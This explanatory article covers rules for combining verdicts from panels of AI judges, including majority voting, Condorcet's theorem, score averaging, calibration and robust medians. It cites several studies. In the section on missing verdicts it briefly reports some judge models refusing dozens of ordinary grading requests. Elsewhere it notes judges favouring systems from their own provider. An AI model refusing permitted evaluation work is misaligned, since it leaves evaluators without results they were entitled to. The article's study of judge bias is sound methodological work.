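# Rules for combining verdicts from several AI judges

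## What judges return and what an aggregation rule has to settle

People who build and compare language models now routinely use other models to grade the outputs. A model that does this is a judge, each thing it grades is an item, and what it returns for an item is its verdict. Any single judge has quirks, so evaluators often send the same items to a panel of several judges. They then need a procedure, called an aggregation rule, to turn the panel's verdicts into one.

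Suppose five judges grade one answer to a factual question, and three return "correct" while two return "incorrect". A majority vote gives "correct". But if the three are right on 60% of answers like this one and the two dissenters on 90%, the verdicts favour "incorrect" by 24 to 1, assuming that all five make their mistakes independently and that correct and incorrect answers are equally common. If the three that agree are versions of one model and tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is little more evidence than a single verdict. The verdicts are the same in each case, and only the evaluator's knowledge of the judges changes. Aggregation rules differ mostly in how they use that knowledge or manage without it.

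The problem is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority of voters is more reliable than one voter. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers errs without knowing the right answers. Researchers began applying it widely in the late 2000s to labels bought from online crowds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) connects today's panels of language models to all of this earlier work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an early statement of the panel idea for language models. It replaced one large judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The three voted when the verdict was "correct" or "incorrect", but the researchers averaged scores from 1 to 5 because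 three judges often produced no clear majority.

All four models are long out of date, but the results explain why the idea caught on. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.763 with human graders, against 0.627 for GPT-4. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost seven to eight times less. But on HotpotQA, another question set, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel, at 0.873 against 0.867. And GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when the researchers added an instruction not to overthink, so a poor prompt accounts for most of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel.

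### Four kinds of verdict

A judge can return a class ("correct" or "incorrect"), a score, a preference between two responses, or a probability. The evaluator chooses which. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, asked ten language models for verdicts in four different ways:

- a quality score from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", which the researchers turned into the numbers 1 to 5;
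- a yes or no on whether the response was good, from which they took the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together;
- a preference between the response and a fixed one from an older GPT-4, coded from −2 to +2.

They added eight reward models, which output a single quality score, and used each of the resulting 48 judges to rank 63 systems. The way they asked for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

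Some conversions between the four kinds are easy, but each loses information. Two scores for the same prompt give a preference, and a cut at one half turns a probability into a class. After that cut, judges that put the chance of "correct" at 0.51 and 0.99 cast the same vote, and the Dawid–Skene model, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it, uses only the votes. Scores on a fine scale can also be less informative than they look. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that scores for single responses shifted between runs, clustered near the top of the scale and often tied.

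The table below sorts the main rules by the kind of verdict they work on. Majority voting takes the most common verdict, and score averaging takes the mean. Weighted voting gives more weight to reliable judges. A latent-class model treats each item's true class as unobserved and infers it, along with the judges' error rates, from the verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each system a strength and calculates the chance that one system beats another from the difference between their strengths. A labelled sample, in the last column, is a set of items whose right answers the evaluator already has.

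| Rule | Works directly on | Works after conversion on | Labelled sample needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | classes, preferences | scores and probabilities, cut at a threshold | no |
| Score averaging | scores, probabilities | classes and preferences, coded as numbers | no |
| Weighted voting | classes, preferences | scores and probabilities, cut at a threshold | yes, unless a latent-class model supplies the weights |
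| Latent-class models (Dawid–Skene) | classes, preferences | scores and probabilities, cut into a few grades | no |
| Bradley–Terry pooling | preferences | pairs of scores for the same prompt | no |

Unlike the other rules, Bradley–Terry pooling ranks systems instead of giving a verdict on each item. In its ordinary form, it weights all judges equally. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a reliability term for each judge and estimates it from the comparisons themselves.

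### The panel as a table

All of these rules start from a table with K judges as rows and N items as columns. Real tables can be large. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used 174 judges and 1,865 items on one benchmark. The invented table here has five judges and six answers, and each judge returns "yes" if it grades the answer as correct. Item 1 is the disputed answer from the opening example.

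| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label** | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 of 6 |
| Judge B | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | no | 3 of 5 |
| Judge C | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | 4 of 6 |
| Judge D | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 6 of 6 |
| Judge E | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | 5 of 6 |

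A *reference label* is the answer the evaluator treats as correct, usually from a human grader or a checkable solution. The reference label for item 1 is "no", so the majority is wrong on that item. *Accuracy* is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference labels, which is 4 of 6 for Judge A. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. Judge A is lenient, because it passed a wrong answer in both of its errors. Judge C has the same accuracy but passed one wrong answer and rejected one correct answer.

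A *confusion matrix* shows this difference by listing how often the judge returns each verdict for each true class. Judge A returns "yes" for all three correct answers and for two of the three incorrect ones. Judge C judges two of the three answers correctly in each class.

*Conditional independence* means that, among items of the same true class, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Judges A and B seem to violate this, since B passes the same two of the three incorrect answers that A does, but six items are far too few to establish this or any of the error rates above. Many derivations still require conditional independence. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) assume it as their baseline in *ROPOLL*, but note that real judges violate it because their developers train them on overlapping text.

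An aggregation rule must also handle missing verdicts, such as Judge B's on item 5. Judges sometimes refuse requests or return text from which a program can't extract a verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models compare pairs of responses from 4,000 conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. Li's method uses only the remaining judges when a verdict is missing. Kohli filled the few gaps with a pseudo-random class. Recording a fixed value such as zero, a practice Acharya and colleagues describe, is worse, because zero is a harsh verdict on a quality scale and the rule would treat it as a real one. On one benchmark, the smallest judge in their pool failed in this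 way on 33% of the multilingual samples.

### Random error, bias and shared error

The remedy for a judge's errors depends on their cause. Some errors are random, meaning that the same judge returns a different verdict when given the same item again. Repeated runs or extra judges average this kind of error away. Han and Kim gave each judge 500 of their comparisons three times. GPT-6 Luna returned the same verdict all three times on about 81% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on all of them. Flash-Lite still had a kappa of only 0.30 with the users' votes, and more runs would not raise it because the judge showed no random error in that test.

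The judge's own bias remains after repetition. In the same study, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own provider more than human voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against its provider's. An evaluator with a labelled sample can measure a bias and correct for it. Without one, evaluators usually hope that judges from different companies have biases in different directions that partly cancel. Changing the procedure can also help with some biases. For instance, swapping the order of two responses reveals whether a judge favours whichever comes first, so Han and Kim judged every pair in both orders.

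Errors don't cancel out when the whole panel makes the same one. If all five judges accept the same popular misconception, every rule in the table returns the wrong verdict with high apparent confidence. The evaluator can't detect the mistake from the verdicts alone, because they would look the same if all five judges were right. Adding similar judges doesn't help. The evaluator needs judges that fail on different items, or evidence from outside the panel.

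### Verdicts, probabilities and rankings

The best rule also depends on what the combined verdict is for. Someone who filters training data wants the right verdict on each item. Someone who passes doubtful cases to human reviewers wants a trustworthy probability, meaning that about 80% of the items rated 80% likely to be correct are correct. A company choosing between two systems may only care which is better overall.

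The panel with the most accurate verdicts may not give the best probability estimates. Li compared a panel of only the most accurate judges with one that kept them all. Dropping weak judges could improve the raw accuracy of the combined verdicts. But once Li had used labelled items to adjust the output probabilities, the full panel beat the best five judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a set of hard comparisons, its log-loss was 0.006 against 0.013 (log-loss penalises confident mistakes steeply, and lower is better). Li's explanation is that weak judges tend to disagree with the rest on difficult items, which helps in estimating how certain a verdict is. The advantage depends on having plenty of labels, and Li set aside half of each benchmark for the adjustment.

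Gera and colleagues argue that, for ranking systems, the number of errors a judge makes matters less than how they are distributed across systems. Suppose system X deserves to win 52 of 100 comparisons against system Y. One judge makes only five errors, but all five give Y a win that X deserved. X now has 47 wins, and the order is reversed. Another judge gets 30% of comparisons wrong, regardless of which system deserved to win. X then wins about 51 in 100, so with enough comparisons this judge gets the order right despite being much less accurate.

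In Han and Kim's data, a majority vote of the five judges agreed with users on single items about as well as Haiku did on its own (kappa 0.267 and 0.266). But the majority's ranking of the nine systems put four of the 36 pairs in a different order from the users' ranking, while Haiku's put two. This difference is small, and with only nine systems it could be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna, which hardly agreed with users at all on single items, put 15 pairs in a different order.

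### Questions without one right answer

Items often have no single correct verdict. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural context, and readers may reasonably differ on whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. In such cases, a reference label records what most people chose, or sometimes only what the largest group chose. Kohli acknowledges this about labels based on 100 people's votes per item.

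*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. Measured against the reference label, a judge that returns the second label is as wrong as one that returns the third, although three times as many people chose the second. If the aim is to reproduce the spread of human opinion, the panel's vote shares are a better output than its winning verdict, and a rule that is good at finding the winner may be poor at matching that spread.

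The way evaluators collect labels can hide a rater's indecision. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with a format in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. Only the second format shows when a rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible. In the paper's experiment with five commercial models on toxicity ratings, the judge selected using the usual agreement scores performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for such cases.

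The three low-cost judges in Han and Kim's panel all disagreed with the user's vote at the same time far more often than independence would predict. This is not clear evidence of shared error, because each item had only one vote from one user. If that user picked the response most readers would think worse, every competent judge would disagree with the vote even if nothing were wrong with the panel.

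### Is there a labelled sample, and do the judges err together?

The available rules depend partly on whether the evaluator has a labelled sample. With one, the evaluator can weight the judges by accuracy, correct their biases, adjust probabilities and test one rule against another. Without one, the options are majority voting, averaging, latent-class models and Bradley–Terry pooling. The lack of labels matters less if the judges are about equally good. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its model of the judges, no rule can beat a plain majority in that case. Weights help when the judges differ in quality, and a latent-class model can sometimes learn the weights without labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six judges of mixed quality that erred independently, and weights learned this way gave higher accuracy than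 counting every vote equally.

That simulation made the judges' errors independent. With real judges, the evaluator has to find out whether they err together, which also requires reference labels. Two judges that agree on 90% of items may both be good or may share a fault, and the evaluator can't tell which from their verdicts alone. An evaluator with no reference labels therefore has to make an assumption about whether the judges err together, whichever rule they pick.

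## Majority voting

In a majority vote between two classes, the combined verdict is the class that more than half of the judges choose. With three or more classes, it is the class with the most votes, even if that is less than half. This version is usually called plurality voting. If nine judges split 4–3–2, the class with four votes wins even though five judges chose other classes.

### Ties and missing verdicts

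An odd number of judges prevents ties when there are two classes but not when there are three, since nine judges can split 3–3–3 or 4–4–1. Kohli's nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They tied on 11 of 1,000 items in one dataset and 4 of 1,000 in another. Kohli broke these ties with a fixed pseudo-random function of the item and its votes, so a rerun gives the same verdicts and no class is systematically favored. Without such a rule, the software may settle ties in a way nobody chose. This had happened to the human labels in Kohli's data, where the dataset's code gave ties to whichever label it stored first.

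Missing verdicts can bring ties back, because a panel of five with one refusal can split 2–2. The evaluator must also decide whether a majority means more than half of the votes cast or more than half of the panel. Suppose two of five judges refuse and the other three vote 2–1 to pass an answer. The answer passes if only the votes cast count, which treats a refusal as no information, but it fails if three passes are required, which treats a refusal as a vote to fail. It also helps to check which judges the missing verdicts come from, since one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, produced three quarters of the unreadable replies in Kohli's study.

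### The pass threshold

When the verdicts are "pass" and "fail", an evaluator can use a threshold other than half, such as passing an answer if any judge passes it, or only if all of them do. The table gives the error rates for five judges that err independently, each of which passes 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones.

| Passes required | Incorrect answers passed | Correct answers failed |
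|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% |

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, recommend a special majority when one option is more likely to be right beforehand or when wrongly choosing it does more harm. Each pass from one of these judges multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each fail divides them by 7/3. If only one answer in five is correct, the odds start at 1 to 4. A 3–2 vote to pass raises them to 7 to 12, so the answer is still more likely to be incorrect. A 4–1 vote raises them to about 3 to 1, so the evaluator should require at least four passes. The same threshold is right if correct and incorrect answers are equally common but a false pass does four times as much harm as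 a false failure.

When a panel of judges votes only once, requiring unanimity simply makes it fail more answers. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports results that seem to contradict the table, with majority verdicts producing fewer errors of both kinds than unanimous ones. These results are about juries, however, and jurors who must agree keep talking until they do. The model behind one of the results assumes that a minority that is right is no better at persuading the rest than an equally large minority that is wrong. Adding judges can reduce both kinds of error at once. Three of the judges in the table, voting by majority, would make each error 21.6% of the time, and five would do so 16.3% of the time.

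### Condorcet's theorem

The reason more judges help is Condorcet's theorem. Grofman and colleagues state it with five assumptions:

- the voters choose independently of one another;
- they are all equally accurate;
- the group decides by simple majority;
- there are exactly two options, one of which is correct;
- each option is equally likely to be the correct one beforehand.

Call each judge's accuracy p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0. For an odd number K of judges, m = (K + 1)/2 votes make a majority, and the chance that the majority is right is

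P(K) = Σ C(K, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʰ

where the sum runs over h from m to K, and C(K, h) is the number of ways to choose which h judges are right.

If three judges each have an accuracy of 0.7 and make errors independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five judges, the probabilities that exactly five, four and three are right are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. The total rises to 0.874 with seven judges and 0.901 with nine, so each extra pair adds less than the one before.

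Two new judges change the outcome only if the existing panel is split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. Sometimes they turn a wrong majority into a right one, and sometimes the reverse. The difference between the two probabilities is the gain from adding the pair:

P(K + 2) − P(K) = C(K, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1)

When each judge's accuracy p is 0.7, going from three judges to five raises the majority's accuracy by 3 × 0.21² × 0.4 = 0.053, from 0.784 to 0.837. The last factor, 2p − 1, is negative when p is below one half, so every extra pair of judges makes the majority less accurate. With p = 0.4, a majority of three judges is right with probability 0.352, and a majority of five with probability 0.317.

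A judge with good average accuracy can be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of item, such as wrong answers written in confident prose. On those items, a larger panel of such judges does worse than a smaller one. Evaluators can't tell from the votes when this is happening. As Goodin observes, a 60–40 split among many voters is consistent with an average accuracy of either 0.6 or 0.4.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend the theorem to plurality voting. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one, so an accuracy below one half can be enough. However, the panel's accuracy can rise very slowly as voters are added. If voters choose the right option with probability 0.4 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the right option wins outright with probability 0.410 among 11 voters, barely above a single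 voter's 0.4, and only 0.605 among 51. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it wins outright with probability 0.664 among 11 voters and 0.937 among 51. A panel choosing among several classes therefore needs judges who pick the right class clearly more often than the most common wrong one.

### When no rule can do better

Under the right conditions, majority voting is the best rule there is. Suppose the two classes are equally likely, and each judge is right with the same probability p, above one half, whichever class is true. Suppose also that the judges err independently. If a judges return "yes" and b return "no", those votes have probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ when the truth is "yes" and pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ when it is "no". Dividing one by the other gives

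(p / (1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

Because the classes are equally likely beforehand, this ratio is the odds in favour of "yes", and it is above 1 exactly when a is larger than b. The majority's class is therefore always more probable, so no other rule can be right more often. The corresponding result in *Beyond Majority Voting* also covers more than two classes, provided the evaluator shuffles the class labels at random, which spreads each judge's errors evenly over the wrong classes.

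The condition that judges are equally likely to fail a correct answer and pass an incorrect one is easy to overlook. For example, three lenient judges might each pass 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, with independent errors. A pass then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.4, but a fail divides them by 12, so one fail outweighs two passes. If half of the answers are correct, a majority vote is right 82% of the time and a rule requiring all three passes is right 90% of the time. Requiring three passes instead of two helps here because the judges tend to pass different incorrect answers.

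### Unequal skill

If the judges differ in skill, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.792, well below the best judge alone. The two weaker judges correct the strong one's error when they are both right, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. They outvote it when it is right and they are both wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a net loss in accuracy of 0.108. Adding a second strong judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give a majority accuracy of 0.877, still below 0.9.

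With three independent judges, following the best one beats a majority vote if its odds of being right (its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong) are greater than the product of the other two judges' odds. Shapley and Grofman use accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, where the best judge's odds are 2.33 and the product of the others' is 1.83. A majority vote is then right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the best judge. Raising the weakest judge's accuracy to 0.65 increases the product to 2.79, and a majority vote is then better than the best judge, at 72%.

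Feld and Grofman's *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* shows that a group can be more accurate than its first member even when everyone who joins is less accurate. By the test above, adding two judges to one with an accuracy of 0.9 improves on that judge alone if both have accuracies above 0.75. An evaluator who knows the accuracies can keep weaker judges from making the group less accurate by weighting each judge's vote by the log-odds that it is correct.

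Without labels, however, the evaluator doesn't know which judge is best. Picking a judge at random from the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gives an average accuracy of 0.7, so voting is still better. Moderate differences in skill also have little effect on the majority's accuracy. Judges at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give a majority accuracy of 0.788, almost the same as three judges at 0.7.

### Shared leniency

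Majority voting reduces leniency much less when the judges pass the same bad answers. Suppose a fifth of incorrect answers are so persuasive that each judge passes them with probability 0.8, while each judge passes the rest with probability 0.1. Each judge then passes 24% of incorrect answers overall. If the judges erred independently, a majority of nine would pass only about 4%. Because they tend to pass the same answers, the majority instead passes about 20%, including nearly all of the persuasive ones, and adding more judges doesn't lower that figure.

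The extra votes make the mistake look more certain, because at least seven of the nine judges vote to pass a persuasive wrong answer about 74% of the time. Requiring all nine judges to pass an answer would cut the false passes to about 3%, but if each judge passes 90% of correct answers, the rule would also fail 61% of them.

The ceiling in this example follows from a version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). When some items mislead the voters, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of items that don't as more voters are added, with items on which voters are right half the time counted as half. Judges that never see each other's verdicts can still make the same errors, because they may have the same evidence or interpret it the same way.

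Kohli's panel shows the effect on real items. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The judges also leaned towards seeing contradictions. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, and about half of those errors were contradictions that the reference label didn't support, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. Some of the 51 cases are debatable, because fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the reference label on 22 of them. On the other 29, most annotators disagreed with the entire panel.

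### Asking one judge several times

An evaluator can also give one judge the same item several times and take the majority verdict. This only makes a difference if the replies vary, so the evaluator has to run the judge with some randomness in how it chooses words. More runs make the majority more likely to match the verdict the judge gives most often for that item, whether or not that verdict is right.

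Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and only 20% of the time on the rest. A single run is right 76% of the time. A majority of five runs is right about 80% of the time, and adding more runs barely changes that, because the majority is almost always wrong on items the judge usually gets wrong. Condorcet's formula with an accuracy of 0.76 predicts 91% for five runs.

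*Beyond Majority Voting* derives majority voting as the best way to combine repeated samples from one model, but the proof assumes that the samples are independent once the right answer is fixed. Repeated runs of one judge are not independent on an item that misleads it. A 3–2 split is still a useful sign that the judge is unsure, but a 5–0 result may only reflect a firm bias. In a panel, the evaluator should first reduce each judge's runs to one verdict so that a judge sampled five times doesn't get five votes.

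### When to use it

Majority voting is a sensible choice for an evaluator who has no labelled sample and expects the judges to be about equally good. Judges of similar size and age from different companies may fit that description. A panel of one frontier model and several much smaller ones probably doesn't, and neither does a panel whose judges are all known to favour long answers.

Majority voting also suits results that other people need to check, such as a disputed grade or a public leaderboard. Anyone with the table of verdicts can recount the votes, and there are no fitted weights to argue about. But the evaluator should choose the threshold, the tie rule and the treatment of missing verdicts before looking at the results, because changing any of them can change which answers pass.

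## Averaging scores

Averaging keeps detail that voting loses when the evaluator uses a threshold to turn scores into votes, but it assumes that a point is worth the same from every judge and everywhere on the scale.

### Quality, severity and noise

A simple model splits a judge's score for an item into three parts:

score = item quality − judge severity + noise

Severity is how far below an item's quality a judge scores on average, so a lenient judge has negative severity. Noise is the rest of the difference between score and quality, and it averages zero. Part of the noise changes from run to run, and part is specific to that judge and item, which averages out only if the evaluator adds other judges.

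Suppose K judges have independent noise, each with variance σ². The sum of their noise has variance Kσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by K and its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. If each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the mean of four judges has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mean of nine has 0.4. Correlated noise, which methods such as CARE try to model, shrinks more slowly, and a bias common to all the judges doesn't shrink at all.

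Judges can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. On a second set of essays, in English, the gap was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Yet on the Portuguese essays, all the judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because adding 100 points to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged.

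When one judge is too harsh and another too lenient, averaging their scores partly cancels the errors. Acharya and colleagues compared judges' scores with GPT-4's reference scores on a five-point scale. For truthfulness, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores averaged 0.80 points below the reference, and those of the small model Gemma 4B averaged 0.52 above it. The mean of the two judges' scores would be only 0.14 below it.

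### Missing scores

When every judge scores every item, the panel's average severity lowers all the items' means by the same amount. It therefore doesn't affect comparisons between items, though it can affect whether an item reaches a fixed pass mark.

Averaging can rank answers wrongly when some scores are missing. Suppose one judge scores a point too high, another is accurate and a third scores a point too low. Two answers of quality 7 would each get 8, 7 and 6, for a mean of 7. If the strict judge fails to score the second answer, that answer's mean rises to 7.5, so it appears better. Averaging only the scores from judges that scored both answers removes the error. With more scores, the evaluator can estimate every judge's severity and every answer's quality together, provided the judges have scored enough of the same answers.

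Some evaluators omit some scores on purpose. In *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, judges don't score systems from their own vendor. This guards against favouritism, but if the excluded judge is the strictest of the three, its vendor's systems face more lenient judges than their competitors do.

The cancellation also requires each judge to be equally severe towards every item. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that statistical models of raters usually make this assumption, and that it may be unrealistic. A judge that is harsh only towards short answers will distort a comparison between a short answer and a long one, even when no scores are missing.

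### Judges that use a wider range

Judges can also differ in how far apart they place good and bad answers. Here three judges score two answers from 1 to 10:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.67 | 7 |
| Answer Y | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7.00 | 8 |

X has the higher mean, but Y has the higher median, and two of the three judges prefer Y. Judge 1 puts X ahead by four points, which outweighs the one-point leads the other two give Y.

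Which answer should win depends on how each judge uses the scale. If all three use it in the same way and are equally noisy, a four-point gap is much stronger evidence than a one-point gap, and X should win. But suppose Judge 1's scores across many items have a standard deviation of 2.4, while each of the other judges' scores have one of 0.6. Then every judge's gap between X and Y is 1.67 of that judge's standard deviations. The three preferences are equally strong, so Y should win because two of the three judges prefer it.

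A judge whose scores are more spread out has more influence on the mean, even though every judge has the same nominal weight. Suppose three judges' scores all correlate at 0.5 with one another. If their scores are equally spread out, the panel's mean correlates at 0.82 with each judge. If one judge's scores are three times as spread out as the others', the mean correlates at 0.94 with that judge and 0.71 with each of the other two. The extra influence may be useful if that judge distinguishes better between good and bad answers, but a judge that picks scores at random also has a wide spread.

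### Putting judges on the same scale

The simplest way to correct for a judge's constant severity is to subtract the judge's mean from its scores. If every judge scored every item, this doesn't change how the items rank by average, but it does improve the median. When three judges' severities are far apart, the median is nearly always the middle judge's score, and the other two judges contribute almost nothing unless the evaluator subtracts the means first. After the subtraction, the scores only show how an item compares with the rest of the batch, not whether the whole batch is good.

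Standardising also divides by the judge's standard deviation, which gives every judge the same spread. This can magnify trivial differences. If a judge gives 98 of 100 answers an 8 and the other two a 9, those two get standardised scores of about 7, enough to dominate almost any average. An answer's standardised score also depends on the other answers in the batch.

Both methods can erase real differences when judges see different items. Suppose two perfectly accurate judges grade different batches, one with an average quality of 8 and the other with an average of 5. After the evaluator subtracts each judge's mean, an average answer from either batch gets zero, despite the three-point difference in quality. Assigning items to judges at random makes this unlikely in large batches. Otherwise, the judges need to grade some of the same items so that the evaluator can tell whether low scores come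 from a strict judge or a difficult batch.

Converting each judge's scores to ranks keeps only their order, so differences in severity and range no longer matter. But ranks also discard the size of every gap, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one if no other item falls in between. Coarse scales produce many ties, and ranks have the same problem as standardised scores when batches differ. Asking judges to compare answers directly also avoids differences of scale.

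An evaluator with human scores for some items can instead calibrate each judge's scores to match them. Sunkavalli found that 30–100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. But it didn't remove a judge's disagreements with humans about particular essays.

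The usual straight-line fit also pulls scores towards the middle. If a judge's correlation with human scores is 0.5, its fitted scores are half as spread out as the human ones, so very good essays tend to come out too low and very bad ones too high. This is useful in a panel, because if a judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human ones, its fitted score is the same for every item and doesn't affect the ranking.

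A calibration can go out of date when a provider updates its model. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the judge's severity, by up to 133 points out of 1000. Regrading the same 20 essays after each change was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

If noise follows a normal distribution and all judges are equally noisy, the mean is the most precise way to combine their scores. The median of a large panel has about π/2, or 1.57, times the variance of the mean, so it needs about 57% more judges to be as precise. This ratio is lower for small panels, about 1.35 for three judges and 1.43 for five.

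A single broken judge can't move the median very far. If two judges give an answer 8 and a third gives it 0, the mean falls to 5.33 but the median stays at 8. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two that drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three judges, it is the same as the median.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared all three on human-rated summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The panel had five judges of mixed quality: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order.

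| Dataset | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.521 | 0.523 | 0.538 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.672 | 0.643 | 0.674 |
| WMT22 (translations) | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.418 |

The trimmed mean did best on all three, but its lead over the mean was negligible on two of them. The median did worse than the mean on the same two. Ties are a likely reason, since the median of five whole-number scores is always a whole number, while the mean can fall between two whole numbers.

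When each verdict is 0 or 1, the median of three judges is a majority vote. *DLawBench* uses the median because scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.67, a verdict none of the judges gave. Out of 168,383 sets of three scores, more than half of those in the two categories that require the most legal judgment would have a combined score that differed by over 0.05 if the benchmark used the mean. This shows how much the two rules differ, but not which is closer to a lawyer's opinion.

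It is less clear whether either rule beats using the best judge alone. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) found that averaging several judges' scores selected better responses than using one judge, and that weighting the judges improved the selection slightly more. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. With the models set to high reasoning effort, the median was less accurate on eight test sets, clearly so on two, and more accurate on only one, by a single comparison.

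### Protecting the average from broken judges

Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL for panels whose judges sometimes fail completely. In its contamination model, a judge's scores are right on average when it works, but it fails with some probability α, and its scores can then come from any distribution. For example, a failed judge might give everything top marks, or return text that a program can't read and records as zeros.

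If each judge fails with probability α and failed scores average m, the panel's mean score for an item of quality q is off by α(m − q) on average. For an item of quality 4, if each judge has a 10% chance of recording a zero, the average error is −0.4 points regardless of the number of judges. Acharya and colleagues prove that this bias has no upper limit, because their model allows a failed score to be any number. In practice, scores have a fixed range, and a program can reject anything outside it. One bad score can then shift the mean by at most the width of the scale divided by the number of judges.

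RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. Each judge scores an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its verdict is a point with one coordinate per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. To find it, the program starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. The result stays within a bounded distance of the working judges' scores as long as fewer than half of the judges have failed (at most one in a panel of three).

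The geometric median is the ordinary median when there is only one attribute. With several, it can catch failures that look normal when each attribute is viewed separately. In an example from the paper, the true scores are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a failed judge returns 0 and 5. Each score is possible on its own, but together they put the judge far from the others, so it gets little weight.

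Acharya and colleagues tested this with panels of three drawn from 13 open-weight judges, replacing up to half of the judges' verdicts with artificial failures. They measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the reference scores that gives large misses extra weight:

- When failures set each attribute at random to its minimum or maximum, the geometric median had an error of 1.18 and the mean had 1.45. These figures are for a panel of small judges on HelpSteer 2, a dataset scored from 0 to 4, with 30% of verdicts replaced. Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55 under the same conditions.
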